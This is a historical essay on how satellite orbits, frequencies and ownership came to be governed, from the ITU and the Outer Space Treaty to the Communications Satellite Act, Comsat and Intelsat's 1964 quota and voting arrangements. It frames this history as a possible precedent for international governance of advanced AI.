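# International governance of satellite communications and orbital resources, and its use as a precedent for governing advanced AI

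## Orbits, radio frequencies and the bodies that govern them

Communications satellites relay telephone calls, television and data between places too far apart for a direct radio link. A single satellite can serve dozens of countries, using frequencies that other users also want. Governments were therefore negotiating over the technology by 1961, before anyone had a commercial system in orbit.

Satellite communications raised three separate issues. The first was ownership, meaning who would build, pay for and control the satellites. The second was access to orbits and radio frequencies, since overlapping networks can ruin each other's signals. The third was content, meaning what a satellite operated from one country could transmit into another. According to a United Nations report, speakers at the UN Commission on Human Rights in 1971 raised the need to protect traditional cultures from direct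 international broadcasting by satellite.

Different bodies dealt with satellite ownership and with orbits and frequencies. Intelsat, the international organisation that owned the main world satellite system from 1964 to 2001, settled the question of ownership for most countries, but it could not award orbits. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, is responsible for the procedures for claiming orbits and frequencies. In the mid-1980s, Dizard pointed out in *The Role of International Satellite Networks* that Intelsat attended the ITU's conferences on orbits as an observer without a vote, even though it carried more than half of international traffic. Dizard argued that most ITU members had no prospect of a national satellite, so good service from Intelsat would help them more than a reserved orbit.

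Writers on advanced AI are interested in this history because the United States, well ahead in a strategic technology, chose to share ownership of it with other countries while keeping much of the control. They also look to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which Cold War rivals accepted common limits while space technology was still new.

### How a satellite relay works, and the choice of orbit

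Microwave radio can carry a great deal of information, but it travels in straight lines, so a relay tower on the ground reaches only as far as the horizon. A satellite is high enough to relay signals across an ocean. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Commercial Communications Satellites* (1962), NASA's Leonard Jaffe distinguished passive satellites, which only reflect radio energy, from active ones, which receive a signal from one earth station, amplify it and transmit it to another. Telstar, an active satellite, carried television across the Atlantic in both directions in July 1962. Jaffe cautioned that Telstar was an experiment and that nobody yet knew which design would suit a working system.

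The design of a satellite system depends largon altitude. A satellite about 35,786 km above the equator orbits in the time the Earth takes to turn once, so it stays over one point on the ground. About a third of the Earth's surface has a usable view of it, and three such satellites can serve nearly the whole world outside the polar regions. A satellite at 1,600 km covers roughly a sixth of that area, and the area keeps moving. Two earth stations can communicate through it only while it is above the horizon for both, and then they must switch to another satellite. Engineers also expected satellites in lower orbits to drift into random spacing, so they planned extra satellites to fill the gaps.

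Hughes Aircraft, which was building the Syncom satellite for NASA, told the committee that a station working with moving satellites needed three steerable antennas at $4 million each, two to hand over from one satellite to the next and one as a spare. It estimated that a station for a stationary satellite needed one fixed antenna and would cost about $1 million. The table combines the 1962 Hughes estimates with the signal delay at the speed of light.

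| Orbit | Altitude | Shortest delay, up and down | Satellites for near-continuous service | Earth station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Up to about 2,000 km | 0.01 seconds at 1,600 km | About 50, and more at the lowest altitudes | Tracking antennas |
| Medium | Between low and geostationary | 0.07 seconds at 10,000 km | 40 to 50 | Three tracking antennas, $12 million |
| Geostationary | About 35,786 km | 0.24 seconds | 3 | One fixed antenna, $1 million |

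Hughes estimated that a first system with 20 earth stations would cost $100 million a year at medium altitude and $31 million a year in geostationary orbit. Most of the saving came from launching fewer satellites. The cost of the stations mattered more politically, because each additional country would need $12 million to join a medium-altitude system but only $1 million to join a geostationary one. Hughes argued that only wealthy nations could afford the larger sum. But Hughes was trying to sell a geostationary satellite it had not yet flown, and it conceded that its analysis was not rigorous. In 1960, AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, had estimated that an earth station for a system of 50 moving satellites would cost only $2.5 million.

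Wide access made any satellite system design more expensive. In *Economic Problems of Establishing a Communications Satellite System*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Johnson (1962) judged it cheaper to combine satellites with conventional links than to build many ground stations. Johnson also warned that insisting on many stations would increase the risk of another country having a working system before the United States.

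The drawback of the high orbit was delay. J. R. Pierce, testifying for AT&T, calculated that a speaker would wait about 0.6 seconds for a reply. The wait itself was tolerable, but the echo suppressors that ordinary telephone circuits needed cut off one party while the other spoke, so conversations sometimes stopped with both people talking at once. In response, an engineering paper in the House hearings cited trials at the Stanford Research Institute, where its author had talked for several minutes over a circuit with a 0.8-second delay and noticed nothing. The author admitted that testers could easily bias such trials toward the result they wanted.

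Operators accepted the delay. Satellites in geostationary orbit still earn most of the revenue in satellite communications, according to *Competitive satellite placement and the economic geography of the geostationary orbit* (Rao and Szumilo, 2026), although low-orbit systems such as Starlink now compete for their customers.

### Why the geostationary orbit is scarce

The geostationary orbit is about 265,000 km around, so it has plenty of physical room for satellites. The beam width of ground antennas limits how many can use it.

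Suppose two satellites are 300 km apart and both transmit to the same region on the same frequency. From the ground beneath them, they are less than half a degree apart in the sky. A large antenna of the early 1960s, working at 4 to 6 gigahertz, picked up interference from anything within a cone about 1 degree wide, so an antenna aimed at one satellite would receive both signals mixed together. To avoid this, the operators have to move the satellites at least 1 degree of longitude apart (about 740 km along the orbit), use different frequencies, or aim at different parts of the Earth.

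According to the engineering paper in the House hearings, 360 satellites spaced 1 degree apart can share a frequency if they use a form of FM that resists interference but takes up a lot of spectrum. Single-sideband modulation fits four to five times as many channels into the same band, but it tolerates only a thousandth as much interference. Satellites must then be 9 degrees apart, so only 40 can share the frequency. The number of places in the orbit therefore depends on the equipment, and better antennas increase it.

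Some positions are also worth far more than others. Rao and Szumilo count a satellite as usable up to 76.3 degrees from the point beneath it, where it appears 5 degrees above the horizon. Two stations on the equator, 60 degrees of longitude apart, could therefore both use satellites along about 93 degrees of the orbit, which has room for about ten satellites on one frequency at 9-degree spacing. By Rao and Szumilo's count, 321 commercial satellites occupied 189 of the 360 one-degree positions in 2021, and 183 government satellites occupied 130. The satellites clustered over the Americas, Europe and Asia, while long stretches over the oceans were empty.

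### Telephone monopolies and undersea cables

Around 1960 a state monopoly, often the post office, ran the telephone and telegraph in most countries. In the United States AT&T, a private company under federal regulation, ran most of the telephone network and its long-distance lines. To sell calls to France, an American satellite company needed an earth station there, and the French state would decide whether to have one. Any world system therefore had to offer something to the foreign monopolies, many of which had invested in cables.

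Before satellites, overseas calls went by short-wave radio or undersea cable. The first transatlantic telephone cable opened in 1956, and Electronics World's *Communications Satellites* (1969) credited it with the first reliable overseas telephone service. A Hughes manager put transatlantic cable capacity in 1962 at 36 channels, or about 80 with time-sharing between callers. Syncom's planned successor was to carry 2,400 two-way telephone channels. Jaffe told the House subcommittee that each new cable had filled within weeks and that affordable cables could not carry television.

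*Economic Aspects of Communication Satellite Systems* (Reiger and Meckling, 1961), another RAND paper, asked whether there would be enough traffic to justify the jump in capacity. The number of overseas telephone calls to and from the United States had grown a hundredfold between 1930 and 1959, and fastest when prices fell. With a transatlantic voice channel renting for $240,000, prices had plenty of room to fall further. The cost of a cable rises with its length, while a satellite link costs the same over any distance within the satellite's view. Reiger and Meckling found that, even on fairly pessimistic assumptions, satellites were cheaper per channel than undersea cables on all but short routes if the number of channels was large.

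That proviso gave countries an economic reason to pool their traffic in one system. It rested on guesses about satellites' lifetime in orbit, which Reiger and Meckling called the most uncertain quantity in the calculation.

### The ITU and the UN outer space committee

States founded the ITU in 1865 to manage the first international telegraph networks. It is based in Geneva and has, by its own count, 194 member states, each with one vote. At periodic conferences, members revise the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty that divides the radio spectrum into bands and allocates each band to particular kinds of service. National governments then assign frequencies to operators. Article 44 of the ITU constitution describes frequencies and their associated orbits as "limited natural resources" to which countries should have equitable access. The ITU explains that in many bands governments claim orbital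 positions by filing first and negotiating with their neighbours, while in others the members have reserved a share for every country in advance. A recorded claim brings international recognition and protection from interference, but not ownership. The ITU has little means of enforcing compliance, and Dizard described its registration board as a body that confirmed the outcome of negotiations and could impose no enforceable sanctions. Members still bring it new work. In November 2026, its supreme conference adopted its first resolution on radio for lunar exploration (ITU 2026).

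The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) is a forum in which states negotiate principles and treaties. It does not allocate frequencies or issue licences. The General Assembly created it in 1958 as a temporary body of 18 states and made it permanent a year later, with 24 members, according to *COPUOS History* by UNOOSA, the committee's secretariat. The committee produced all five UN space treaties. It takes decisions by consensus, so a single state can block them. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, put its membership at 110 and argued that growth had made it more legitimate but slower, and that members had to accept weaker texts to reach agreement. The committee's June 2026 session ended without an agreed report or an agenda for the following year.

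### Resolution 1721 and the Outer Space Treaty

The UN General Assembly made the first broad statement of principle on satellite communications in *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1961), usually cited as resolution 1721. It adopted the part on communications without a vote on 20 December 1961. Other parts commended to states the principle that space is free for all to use and closed to national appropriation, set up a public register of launches, and dealt with weather research.

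In part D, on communications, the Assembly said that satellite communication should be available to the world's nations "as soon as practicable on a global and non-discriminatory basis". Its practical steps were modest. It recommended that the ITU use its 1963 radio conference to consider where space communication would require international cooperation, asked the ITU for a report, and invited UN aid programmes to help states survey their needs and develop their domestic networks.

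The Assembly did not call for a single world system, and it left open who would own the satellites or pay for them. "Non-discriminatory" could mean a share in ownership and control, or merely the right to buy service on equal terms. In its reply of May 1962, printed in the House hearings, the ITU kept to its own field, which left ownership open for whichever government acted first. It promised studies and a conference on frequencies, and judged it too early to plan how satellites would join the world's networks.

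The Outer Space Treaty, whose full title begins *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, turned several of the 1961 principles into binding law. Diplomats signed it in London, Moscow and Washington on 27 January 1967. Three of its articles bear most directly on communications satellites:

- Under Article I, states must explore and use outer space for the benefit of all countries, whatever their level of development. All states are free to use it without discrimination and on a basis of equality.
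- Under Article II, no state can appropriate outer space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means.
- Under Article VI, states bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. A company's activities require authorisation and continuing supervision by the appropriate state.

Martinez and Johnson (2026) argue in *Is space a Global Common?* that the first two articles of the Outer Space Treaty do not make space common property, though readers often take them to. In Article I, the parties call the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", but they do not apply the phrase to space itself. Article II rules out national ownership without transferring ownership to humanity. This matters for the geostationary orbit. A state that keeps a satellite in one position for decades acquires no title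 to that position, but a state with no satellite cannot demand rent for a share of common property. The second state has an equal freedom to use the orbit, which is of little use if others have already filled the good positions.

Article VI addresses a different problem, the presence of private firms in a field governed by treaties between states. A company may own and operate satellites, but a government must license it and answer for what it does. When an international organisation operates in space, both the organisation and its members that are parties to the treaty are responsible for compliance.

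## The American choice of a private corporation

In July 1960, AT&T announced plans for its own world satellite system, with 50 satellites about 4,800 to 9,700 km up and 26 earth stations, according to *Telstar*, a history of the company's first satellite published by Invention & Technology. That year, AT&T also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone and broadcasting companies, for permission to launch an experimental satellite. In a history for NASA, David Whalen says the request surprised the government, which had no policy for answering it.

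The Eisenhower administration was content to leave research on communications satellites to private funding. Edward Welsh, who directed the staff of the White House's Space Council, said in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Edward C. Welsh* (1984) that the budget President Kennedy inherited in 1961 contained nothing for this research. It relied on $10 million from an unnamed private company, which Welsh took to be AT&T. In March, Welsh advised Kennedy to provide the $10 million from public funds instead, and in May Kennedy asked Congress for another $50 million.

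The main motive was rivalry with the Soviet Union, which had launched the first satellite and the first astronaut. Communications satellites were one of the few space technologies in which the United States led. William Gilbert Carter, who handled the subject at the State Department from mid-1962, recalled a wish to use this lead to earn the country credit around the world (COMSAT History Project, *Interview with William Gilbert Carter*, 1985). Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) adds that Washington hoped to keep developing countries from turning communist, spread American culture and draw those countries' economies away from the former colonial powers. Developing countries made few international calls, so these aims required a larger and earlier system than paying customers would support.

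### Four forms of ownership

Washington had four broad options:

- A single company, in practice AT&T, could build and own the American part of the system.
- The international carriers, the regulated companies that handled overseas calls and telegrams, could own it jointly.
- The government could own the satellites, through an agency or a public corporation.
- A new private corporation could sell shares both to the carriers and to the public.

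AT&T supported joint ownership by the carriers. According to *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* (Levin, 1965), a detailed legal and economic analysis of the decision, AT&T wanted to keep control of the satellite link and keep the government out. The FCC also favored joint ownership because it regarded a satellite as a "cable in the sky" that belonged with the carriers' other equipment. The smaller carriers wanted protection from AT&T. Western Union feared that AT&T would send so much traffic through its own earth stations that no other company's stations could compete. Manufacturers such as General Electric and Lockheed worried that the carriers would buy equipment from their own subsidiaries.

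The Defense Department was impatient for better communications and was a large customer. Levin cites an estimate that it supplied $19 million of the $88 million that American and foreign companies earned from overseas calls to and from the United States in 1961. Forethought reports that the department preferred private ownership because it expected legislation for a public system to take longer. The department also wanted geostationary satellites, which could work with simple and perhaps portable ground equipment.

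Forethought describes the State Department as favouring public ownership so that diplomats could conduct the negotiations, but Carter remembered the department as divided. Some officials opposed a for-profit company and leaned toward a forum like the United Nations, with one vote for each country. Carter's own bureau thought such a body would argue for years without reaching any agreement.

The Justice Department was concerned about monopoly. According to Forethought, it too preferred public ownership, but by 1962 its official Nicholas Katzenbach was defending the mixed corporation before several congressional committees. *The Communications Satellite Corporation* (Schrader, 1965) credits Katzenbach with devising it as a compromise. NASA also had an interest, because any owner would need its rockets. It was already funding two alternatives to AT&T's satellite, Relay from RCA and Syncom from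 Hughes Aircraft. However, Welsh recalled that NASA sided with the FCC and the carriers on ownership.

Welsh, who drafted the administration's bill in late 1961, believed that private companies should do whatever they could do in the public interest. He was sure that Congress would reject a government corporation. Senator Robert Kerr of Oklahoma introduced a rival bill under which only carriers could own the system, at $1 million a share. The carrier with the most business would hold the most stock, which Welsh considered a gift to AT&T. Welsh's own draft set the price at $1,000 a share, to discourage people of modest means from gambling on an untried business. Kennedy lowered the price so that more of them could buy shares.

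### Telstar's orbit and Syncom's

The choice of owner was also likely to affect the type of satellite. AT&T preferred medium orbits because existing rockets could reach them and the signal delay was short. NASA launched Telstar for the company in July 1962 as a trial of that approach. The satellite could relay one television channel or 60 two-way telephone circuits. The antenna that tracked it from Andover, Maine, weighed 370 tons. Radiation disabled the satellite within months.

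Such equipment made sense on busy routes. Most of the world's international traffic began or ended in the United States, and much of the American share was with Europe. AT&T's 50 satellites would have covered the globe, but a country without an expensive station could not have used them. Levin reproduces cost figures from RAND, which, unlike Hughes, was not selling a satellite. These figures also show lower costs for geostationary stations. The table compares systems with 16 stations, in millions of dollars.

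| | Medium orbit, 18 satellites | Geostationary, 6 satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Building one earth station | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| Running it for a year | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Whole system per year, after some improvement in satellites and rockets | 114.8 | 157.7 |
| Whole system per year, after further improvement | 88.8 | 46.6 |

The annual figures for the whole system spread the cost of building it over 15 years at 16% interest. Ground stations for a geostationary system were far cheaper from the start, but each satellite cost much more to build and launch, so the system as a whole became cheaper only when satellites lasted longer and launches failed less often. Syncom first worked in July 1963, after Congress had debated the bill, so AT&T's preference was a reasonable engineering judgement at the time of the debate.

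Congress did not specify which type of orbit the new corporation, Comsat, should use. According to Whalen, Comsat began with enough capital for dozens of medium-orbit satellites. It then turned down a joint offer from AT&T and RCA for a medium-orbit satellite, partly because of cost, and ordered a geostationary one from Hughes in April 1964.

### The filibuster

The House passed the administration's bill by 354 votes to 9. In the Senate, a group of mostly liberal Democrats tried to block it with a filibuster. Their leaders included Wayne Morse of Oregon, who led them on the floor, and Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who chaired the antitrust subcommittee. Bernard Fensterwald, the subcommittee's staff director, described their aims in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Bernard Fensterwald* (1985). They wanted the government to keep the system it had paid to develop or, failing that,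 to offer the research to every company and let them compete. They thought satellites did not require a monopoly, as long as someone regulated orbits and frequencies.

They also objected to letting a company conduct foreign policy. Under the bill, Comsat would negotiate with other countries and keep the State Department informed. To advance the bill, the administration agreed to further hearings, at which Secretary of State Dean Rusk testified. Carter and the department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, prepared the argument that, because the Constitution makes the President responsible for foreign policy, he could decide through the Secretary of State that a negotiation was political enough for diplomats to lead. Friendly senators repeated this on the floor to make it part of the bill's legislative history. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee wanted the rule in the text itself, but lost 56 to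 19 on 13 August 1962, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes.

In the same week, the Senate voted 63 to 27 to end the filibuster, three votes more than necessary. Time's *Silence in the Senate* reported that the Senate had not cut off a debate this way since 1927. Senators then voted 73 to 13 to set aside Morse's amendment for a government satellite authority.

Fensterwald insisted that the opponents had nearly won. He said they had only needed to hold the floor past 30 June, when routine laws would lapse and the White House would have to drop the bill. That date cannot be right, because the vote was in mid-August. The narrow margin makes it plausible that a longer delay would have killed the bill, but the vote on Morse's amendment shows that government ownership had little support.

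### The Communications Satellite Act

Kennedy signed the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* on 31 August. The act committed the United States to a commercial satellite system built "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries", as quickly as practicable, with attention to poorer countries as well as rich ones. The United States would participate through a private, for-profit corporation, legally separate from the government.

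Congress reserved half of each share issue for carriers that the FCC had approved. Anyone else could buy the other half, but no single outside investor could own more than 10% of the company, and foreigners could hold at most a fifth of the shares not held by carriers. The initial share price could not exceed $100. The board had 15 members, all American citizens. The carriers elected six, the other shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three with the Senate's consent. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, which kept AT&T from choosing all six of the carriers' directors. According to Welsh, the presidential directors were Kerr's idea. Welsh had opposed it because he thought it blurred the line between a private company and a public one.

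Federal agencies kept extensive powers over the company:

- The President supervised its dealings with foreign governments, had to ensure timely arrangements for foreign participation, and approved its articles of incorporation.
- NASA advised on technology and supplied launches, for which the company had to reimburse it.
- The FCC regulated rates and accounts, approved the system's technical design, licensed earth stations, enforced competitive purchasing, and had to authorise borrowing and later share issues.
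- The Secretary of State could advise that service to a particular foreign country was in the national interest, and the FCC then had to start proceedings to require it.

The last of these powers offered a way to reach countries that a profit-seeking company would have ignored. Congress said much less about how other countries would share in the system. According to Carter, the Act's generous language about cooperation had no plan behind it.

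The company was incorporated on 1 February 1963, with a former chairman of Standard Oil of New Jersey as its chairman and a former under secretary of the Air Force as its president. Until it could sell shares, it depended on bank loans that needed FCC approval, which gave the commission power over it. That summer the commission approved a $600,000 loan but reserved $500,000 of it for research and design. The company objected that its own management should decide how to spend the money. Schrader thought such control put the company's private status in doubt, and that a court might one day have to settle the question.

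Comsat put 10 million shares on sale at $20 each on 2 June 1964. According to the company, investors ordered more than that number on the first day, and it received about $196 million. More than 130,000 members of the public bought half the shares, and 163 carriers bought the other half. AT&T bought 27.5% of the company.

### Was an AT&T monopoly the alternative?

Forethought, which has proposed Intelsat as a model for governing advanced AI, argues that without government action AT&T would probably have gained a monopoly and used medium-orbit satellites to serve only developed countries. AT&T had the means. Levin notes that it and the British Post Office expected to spend $363 million on new undersea cables between 1963 and 1965, about as much as a satellite system would cost. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission also describes AT&T as ready to build a global system alone.

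Yet Levin found that nobody formally proposed single-company ownership in Congress. AT&T asked for a joint venture of carriers, which manufacturers and the public might join later. Levin suspected that this was a tactical choice, since AT&T could lose a contest with public ownership. He thought the company might have done better to launch a complete set of experimental satellites before Congress decided who should own the system. But AT&T had no rockets and had needed six months of negotiation with NASA to get a single launch for Telstar, so the government could have stopped a private system without passing a law.

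Limited demand was another obstacle. AT&T estimated that the world had 550 overseas telephone circuits in 1961 and would need 3,000 in 1970, while each satellite in its plan could carry 2,400 voice channels. Levin reviewed early forecasts, none of which showed a global system covering its costs before 1970 or 1975. He expected perhaps one link, between the United States and Western Europe, to be viable in the near future.

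The realistic alternative was therefore a consortium of carriers in which AT&T held the largest stake, much as Kerr had proposed. To a small carrier or a rival manufacturer, this might have been little different from a monopoly. The consortium would probably have started in medium orbit, because AT&T had designed a satellite for it, whereas the Act left Comsat free to reject that design. The carriers would have been less likely to stay in medium orbit once Syncom had worked and the costs had shifted. There is a stronger case that they would have neglected poor countries, which had little traffic to offer in any orbit.

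### Public research and private owners

Critics called the Act a giveaway. The Texas Observer's *The Democratic Party Betrays Its Tradition* (1962) claimed that taxpayers had spent ten times as much as AT&T to make satellite communication possible, and would now pay again whenever the government used the system. Schrader, a more neutral observer, agreed that public money had financed nearly everything a working satellite system needed.

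Whalen disputes this in *The Origins of Satellite Communications, 1945-1965*. He finds that AT&T and Hughes developed most of the satellite technology privately, and that a market existed before the government stepped in. AT&T spent about $50 million on Telstar and paid NASA another $3 million for the launch. It also had to give NASA worldwide rights to any resulting patents, which NASA could license to competitors free of charge.

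The two sides were partly counting different things. Private companies did much of the work on the satellites, but government programmes produced the rockets needed to launch them. The size of any gift to Comsat's shareholders therefore depended on what NASA charged for a launch. Congress required Comsat to reimburse NASA, but Levin pointed out that it was still undecided whether the price would include overheads and a share of the rockets' development costs. The public could also recover some of its money through cheaper calls, since the FCC had to ensure that savings from satellites reached customers, but Levin reported widespread doubts about the commission's record in regulating rates.

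The Act's limits on carriers' shares and votes prevented AT&T from acquiring a controlling interest in Comsat, although The Harvard Crimson's *Really Free Enterprise* said in 1963 that the Act allowed it. Fensterwald maintained that AT&T dominated Comsat anyway because it was by far the most powerful shareholder.

Invention & Technology makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the Act left AT&T with too little reason to use satellites. Regulators guaranteed the company a return on what it spent on cables, but Congress barred carriers from counting their voting shares in Comsat toward the investment that earned such a return. Cables were therefore a safer investment for AT&T than satellites, and it did not have to share the profits from them. The magazine also blames the Act for holding back domestic satellites in the United States for almost a decade, during which Canada launched its own.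 Much of that delay, however, came from FCC rulings in 1966 that protected the carriers. The Act itself allowed additional satellite systems where the national interest required them.

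## Intelsat under the interim agreements

In September 1962, within weeks of the Communications Satellite Act, the British and Canadian governments asked the US government what sort of international organisation it had in mind. Carter of the State Department told the COMSAT History Project that nobody had an answer. He wrote a position paper that, by his count, 14 agencies approved. The three governments met in October, during the Cuban missile crisis, and the American delegation offered other countries part ownership of the satellites, a say in decisions about them, and a chance to compete for contracts.

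It took nearly two more years to turn this offer into the interim agreements of August 1964, the two linked treaties that set up Intelsat.

### Who negotiated and who did not

American officials first negotiated with the countries whose traffic would make the system profitable. The talks began with Western Europe and Canada, and Australia and Japan joined later. According to Carter, the system would not have been economically viable without the Europeans.

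Some developing countries wanted to hold the negotiations under the UN or the ITU. The State Department, Comsat and the carriers opposed this because each country would have had one vote in those bodies, and they expected endless debate. Carter also recalled that the Soviet Union controlled a fair number of votes in the ITU.

The United States still had to go through the ITU to get frequencies for a commercial system. At the ITU's radio conference in autumn 1963, American officials feared that developing countries would refuse to allocate frequencies to a system they could not afford to join, and that the Europeans would stall while they caught up on technology. While the conference was under way, the Americans set up a telephone link from Geneva to New York through a Syncom satellite, using a Navy ship at Rota in Spain as the earth station. Delegates used the link to call their ambassadors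 at the UN, and the conference went on to allocate the frequencies.

Carter believed that these calls settled the choice of geostationary orbit, because the heads of national telephone services could hear that the delay was tolerable. He exaggerated, since American officials still described the choice as open in February 1964. But the orbit affected which countries would want to join. Some European telephone services preferred medium orbits, and Carter suspected a political motive. Calls between Europe's former colonies and the rest of the world went through London or Paris, and a country with its own cheap earth station could bypass both.

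The Soviet Union was the other major absentee. The United States had proposed talks in February 1963, and the Soviet Union accepted a year later. According to *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, a State Department collection of diplomatic documents, the department's legal adviser, Chayes, recommended waiting until June 1964, when the talks with Europe would be far enough along to keep the risks of Soviet participation small. When the two sides met in Geneva, the Soviet delegates objected that the United States would have majority control because the planners had counted telephone traffic and given little weight to television. They also feared that the founders would impose onerous terms on countries that joined later.

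### Why the Europeans bargained as a bloc

Telephone companies were used to arranging cables in two-party agreements, with one company at each end. Philip Graham, the first head of the group that set up Comsat, wanted to negotiate satellite agreements the same way, one country at a time. Carter toured Western Europe in November 1962 to prevent this, and also to keep Britain from appearing to speak for Washington. He found that foreign ministries were taking an interest in a subject they had always left to telephone officials. By his account, the Europeans concluded that Comsat would get the better of each of them in separate talks.

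European governments formed the European Conference on Satellite Communications, which had 22 members, and met the Americans and Canadians in Rome in February 1964. Comsat then tried again to negotiate with the members separately. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*, written in March, reports that the Italian ambassador replied for the conference that its members were "determined to negotiate in common". A British official told the Americans that his government and the French considered the political stake "enormous". Within weeks, the United States agreed to a joint meeting.

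The Europeans could not threaten to build a rival system because they would have no rocket to launch it for several years. But they could refuse to connect their telephone networks to Comsat's satellites, and refusing together would do more damage than refusing separately. They also had some leverage from an American plan for the Defense Department to use up to half of the system for military and other government communications. Sweden and Austria said they could not join such a system, and President Johnson's telecommunications adviser warned that the plan made American talk of a peaceful global system look hypocritical. The American military eventually built its own satellites.

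### Control now, renegotiation later

Officials in Washington knew that their lead was temporary. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written for the Rome meeting, stated that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" while the country had a monopoly on rockets and satellite technology. The department expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting Comsat manage the interim one.

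European governments feared permanent domination by American technology, and their industries wanted time to catch up. The United States wanted a quick agreement while it was still ahead of the Soviet Union. It therefore proposed calling the arrangements "interim". The Europeans could accept a junior position for a few years and bargain again when they were stronger. Comsat hoped to do the job so well that it would keep a leading role.

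Article IX of the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) required Intelsat's governing committee to submit a report on permanent arrangements, covering "all shades of opinion", by 1 January 1969. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the parties were to aim for a new treaty by the start of 1970. They agreed in advance that the treaty would be open to every ITU member, protect the money already invested and give every party a chance to help determine general policy.

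The interim agreement gave the Europeans a date for talks on its replacement but did not set an end date for American control. Under Article XV, it stayed in force until the replacement took effect, so any delay favoured the United States, which preferred the existing terms. The replacement took effect in 1973, three years after the target.

Dividing the arrangements into two agreements also made them easier to accept. Governments signed the main agreement, which contained the political rules. Each government then either signed the Special Agreement, which covered payments, contracts and operations, or named a telecommunications body to sign it. Comsat signed for the United States, and the post office or telephone administration signed for most European countries. Carter thought a single treaty would have set foreign ministries against telephone services.

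In the negotiations, State Department diplomats spoke on political questions and Comsat's John Johnson spoke on operational ones. In June 1964, Comsat's chairman, Leo Welch, threatened to keep Johnson away from a drafting session in London unless Johnson led the delegation. Comsat was about to sell shares or had just begun to, and the State Department had to comment on its registration statement. Welch gave in after officials, according to Carter, read him a draft comment by telephone. The draft warned investors that there was no prospect of any international agreement because Comsat refused to take part.

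Nineteen countries attended the final conference in Washington in July. *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a note in a law journal, lists 11 countries that signed first and 34 that signed later. The agreements entered into force on 20 August 1964, the day they opened for signature, because only two governments had to accept them.

### Owners, manager and contractors

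Intelsat was at first a joint venture with no corporate existence. The signatories owned the space segment, meaning the satellites and the equipment that controlled them, "in undivided shares". A signatory with a 5% share owned 5% of every satellite and could not claim a particular satellite or channel as its own. Earth stations remained outside the venture, but each needed the committee's approval before it could use the satellites.

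Each signatory's share, or quota, determined how much it paid, how much it owned and how many votes it had. The parties estimated that the space segment would cost $200 million. Comsat's share came to $122 million, the British Post Office's to $16.8 million and the Vatican's to $100,000. Comsat had just raised nearly $200 million from its own shareholders. Carter called the share sale partly a negotiating ploy, since it allowed Comsat to tell the Europeans that it did not need their money.

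The Interim Communications Satellite Committee governed the venture. A signatory with a quota of at least 1.5% had a seat, and those with smaller quotas could combine them to reach that level. Sweden, Denmark and Norway together had exactly 1.5%. The committee set a charge per unit of satellite use, generally high enough to cover running costs, repay the investment and provide a return on it. Signatories received the repayment and return in proportion to their quotas. A country that used the satellites heavily but had invested little therefore helped pay the larger investors.

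Comsat managed the system under the committee's general policies and specific decisions. It drew up budgets, recommended satellite designs, chose contractors, signed contracts in its own name and operated the satellites. It needed the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000. The other signatories reimbursed Comsat for their share of its costs, including what it had spent before the agreements, and paid it a fee for managing the system.

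The rules on contracts were a compromise that favored the United States. The committee and Comsat had to seek the best equipment at the best price. They were to distribute work among member countries in proportion to quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time, so France, with a quota of 6.1%, could not demand 6.1% of the contracts. American firms had far more experience, so comparable bids would be rare.

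The Special Agreement gave members only limited access to inventions and technical data, although Forethought lists free access to all of them among the benefits of membership. Contractors normally had to disclose inventions that arose directly from Intelsat's work, and any member's firms could use them without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own satellites. For example, a German company could use the knowledge to bid for an Intelsat contract, but had no right under the agreement to use it in a German satellite. The rule did not cover rockets or contracts that Comsat had signed before August 1964, including the one for Intelsat's first satellite. For those earlier contracts, Comsat only had to make its best efforts to obtain the data.

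### The voting arithmetic

The negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic in 1968, using figures from ITU planners and a meeting of experts in Montreal. In an October 1967 paper, the US government admitted that the data were preliminary and left out much of the likely use, including all non-voice traffic. Forethought says the forecasters counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 km, which raised the American share because of places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

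The table gives the quotas from the annex to the Special Agreement. The last column shows the maximum dilution by new members. Their original quotas could not total more than 17%, and other members' quotas shrank proportionally as new members joined.

| Signatories from | Quota in August 1964 (%) | With new members at 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | 7.0 |
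| France | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Twelve other European states | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Canada | 3.75 | 3.1 |
| Australia | 2.75 | 2.3 |
| Japan | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| New members | 0 | 17.0 |

Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%. This appears to be a slip, since the 19 quotas add up to 100% only if the American one is 61.0%. The difference matters because new members could reduce the American share to 83% of its initial value. That would have left the United States with 50.6%, still a majority, whereas an initial share of 60.1% would have fallen to 49.9%.

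The committee was supposed to seek unanimity. If it could not agree, a simple majority of the votes cast decided ordinary questions, so Comsat could win alone as long as there was a quorum. A quorum required members holding at least 8.5 votes in addition to Comsat's. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so a European boycott could not stop a meeting that those three attended.

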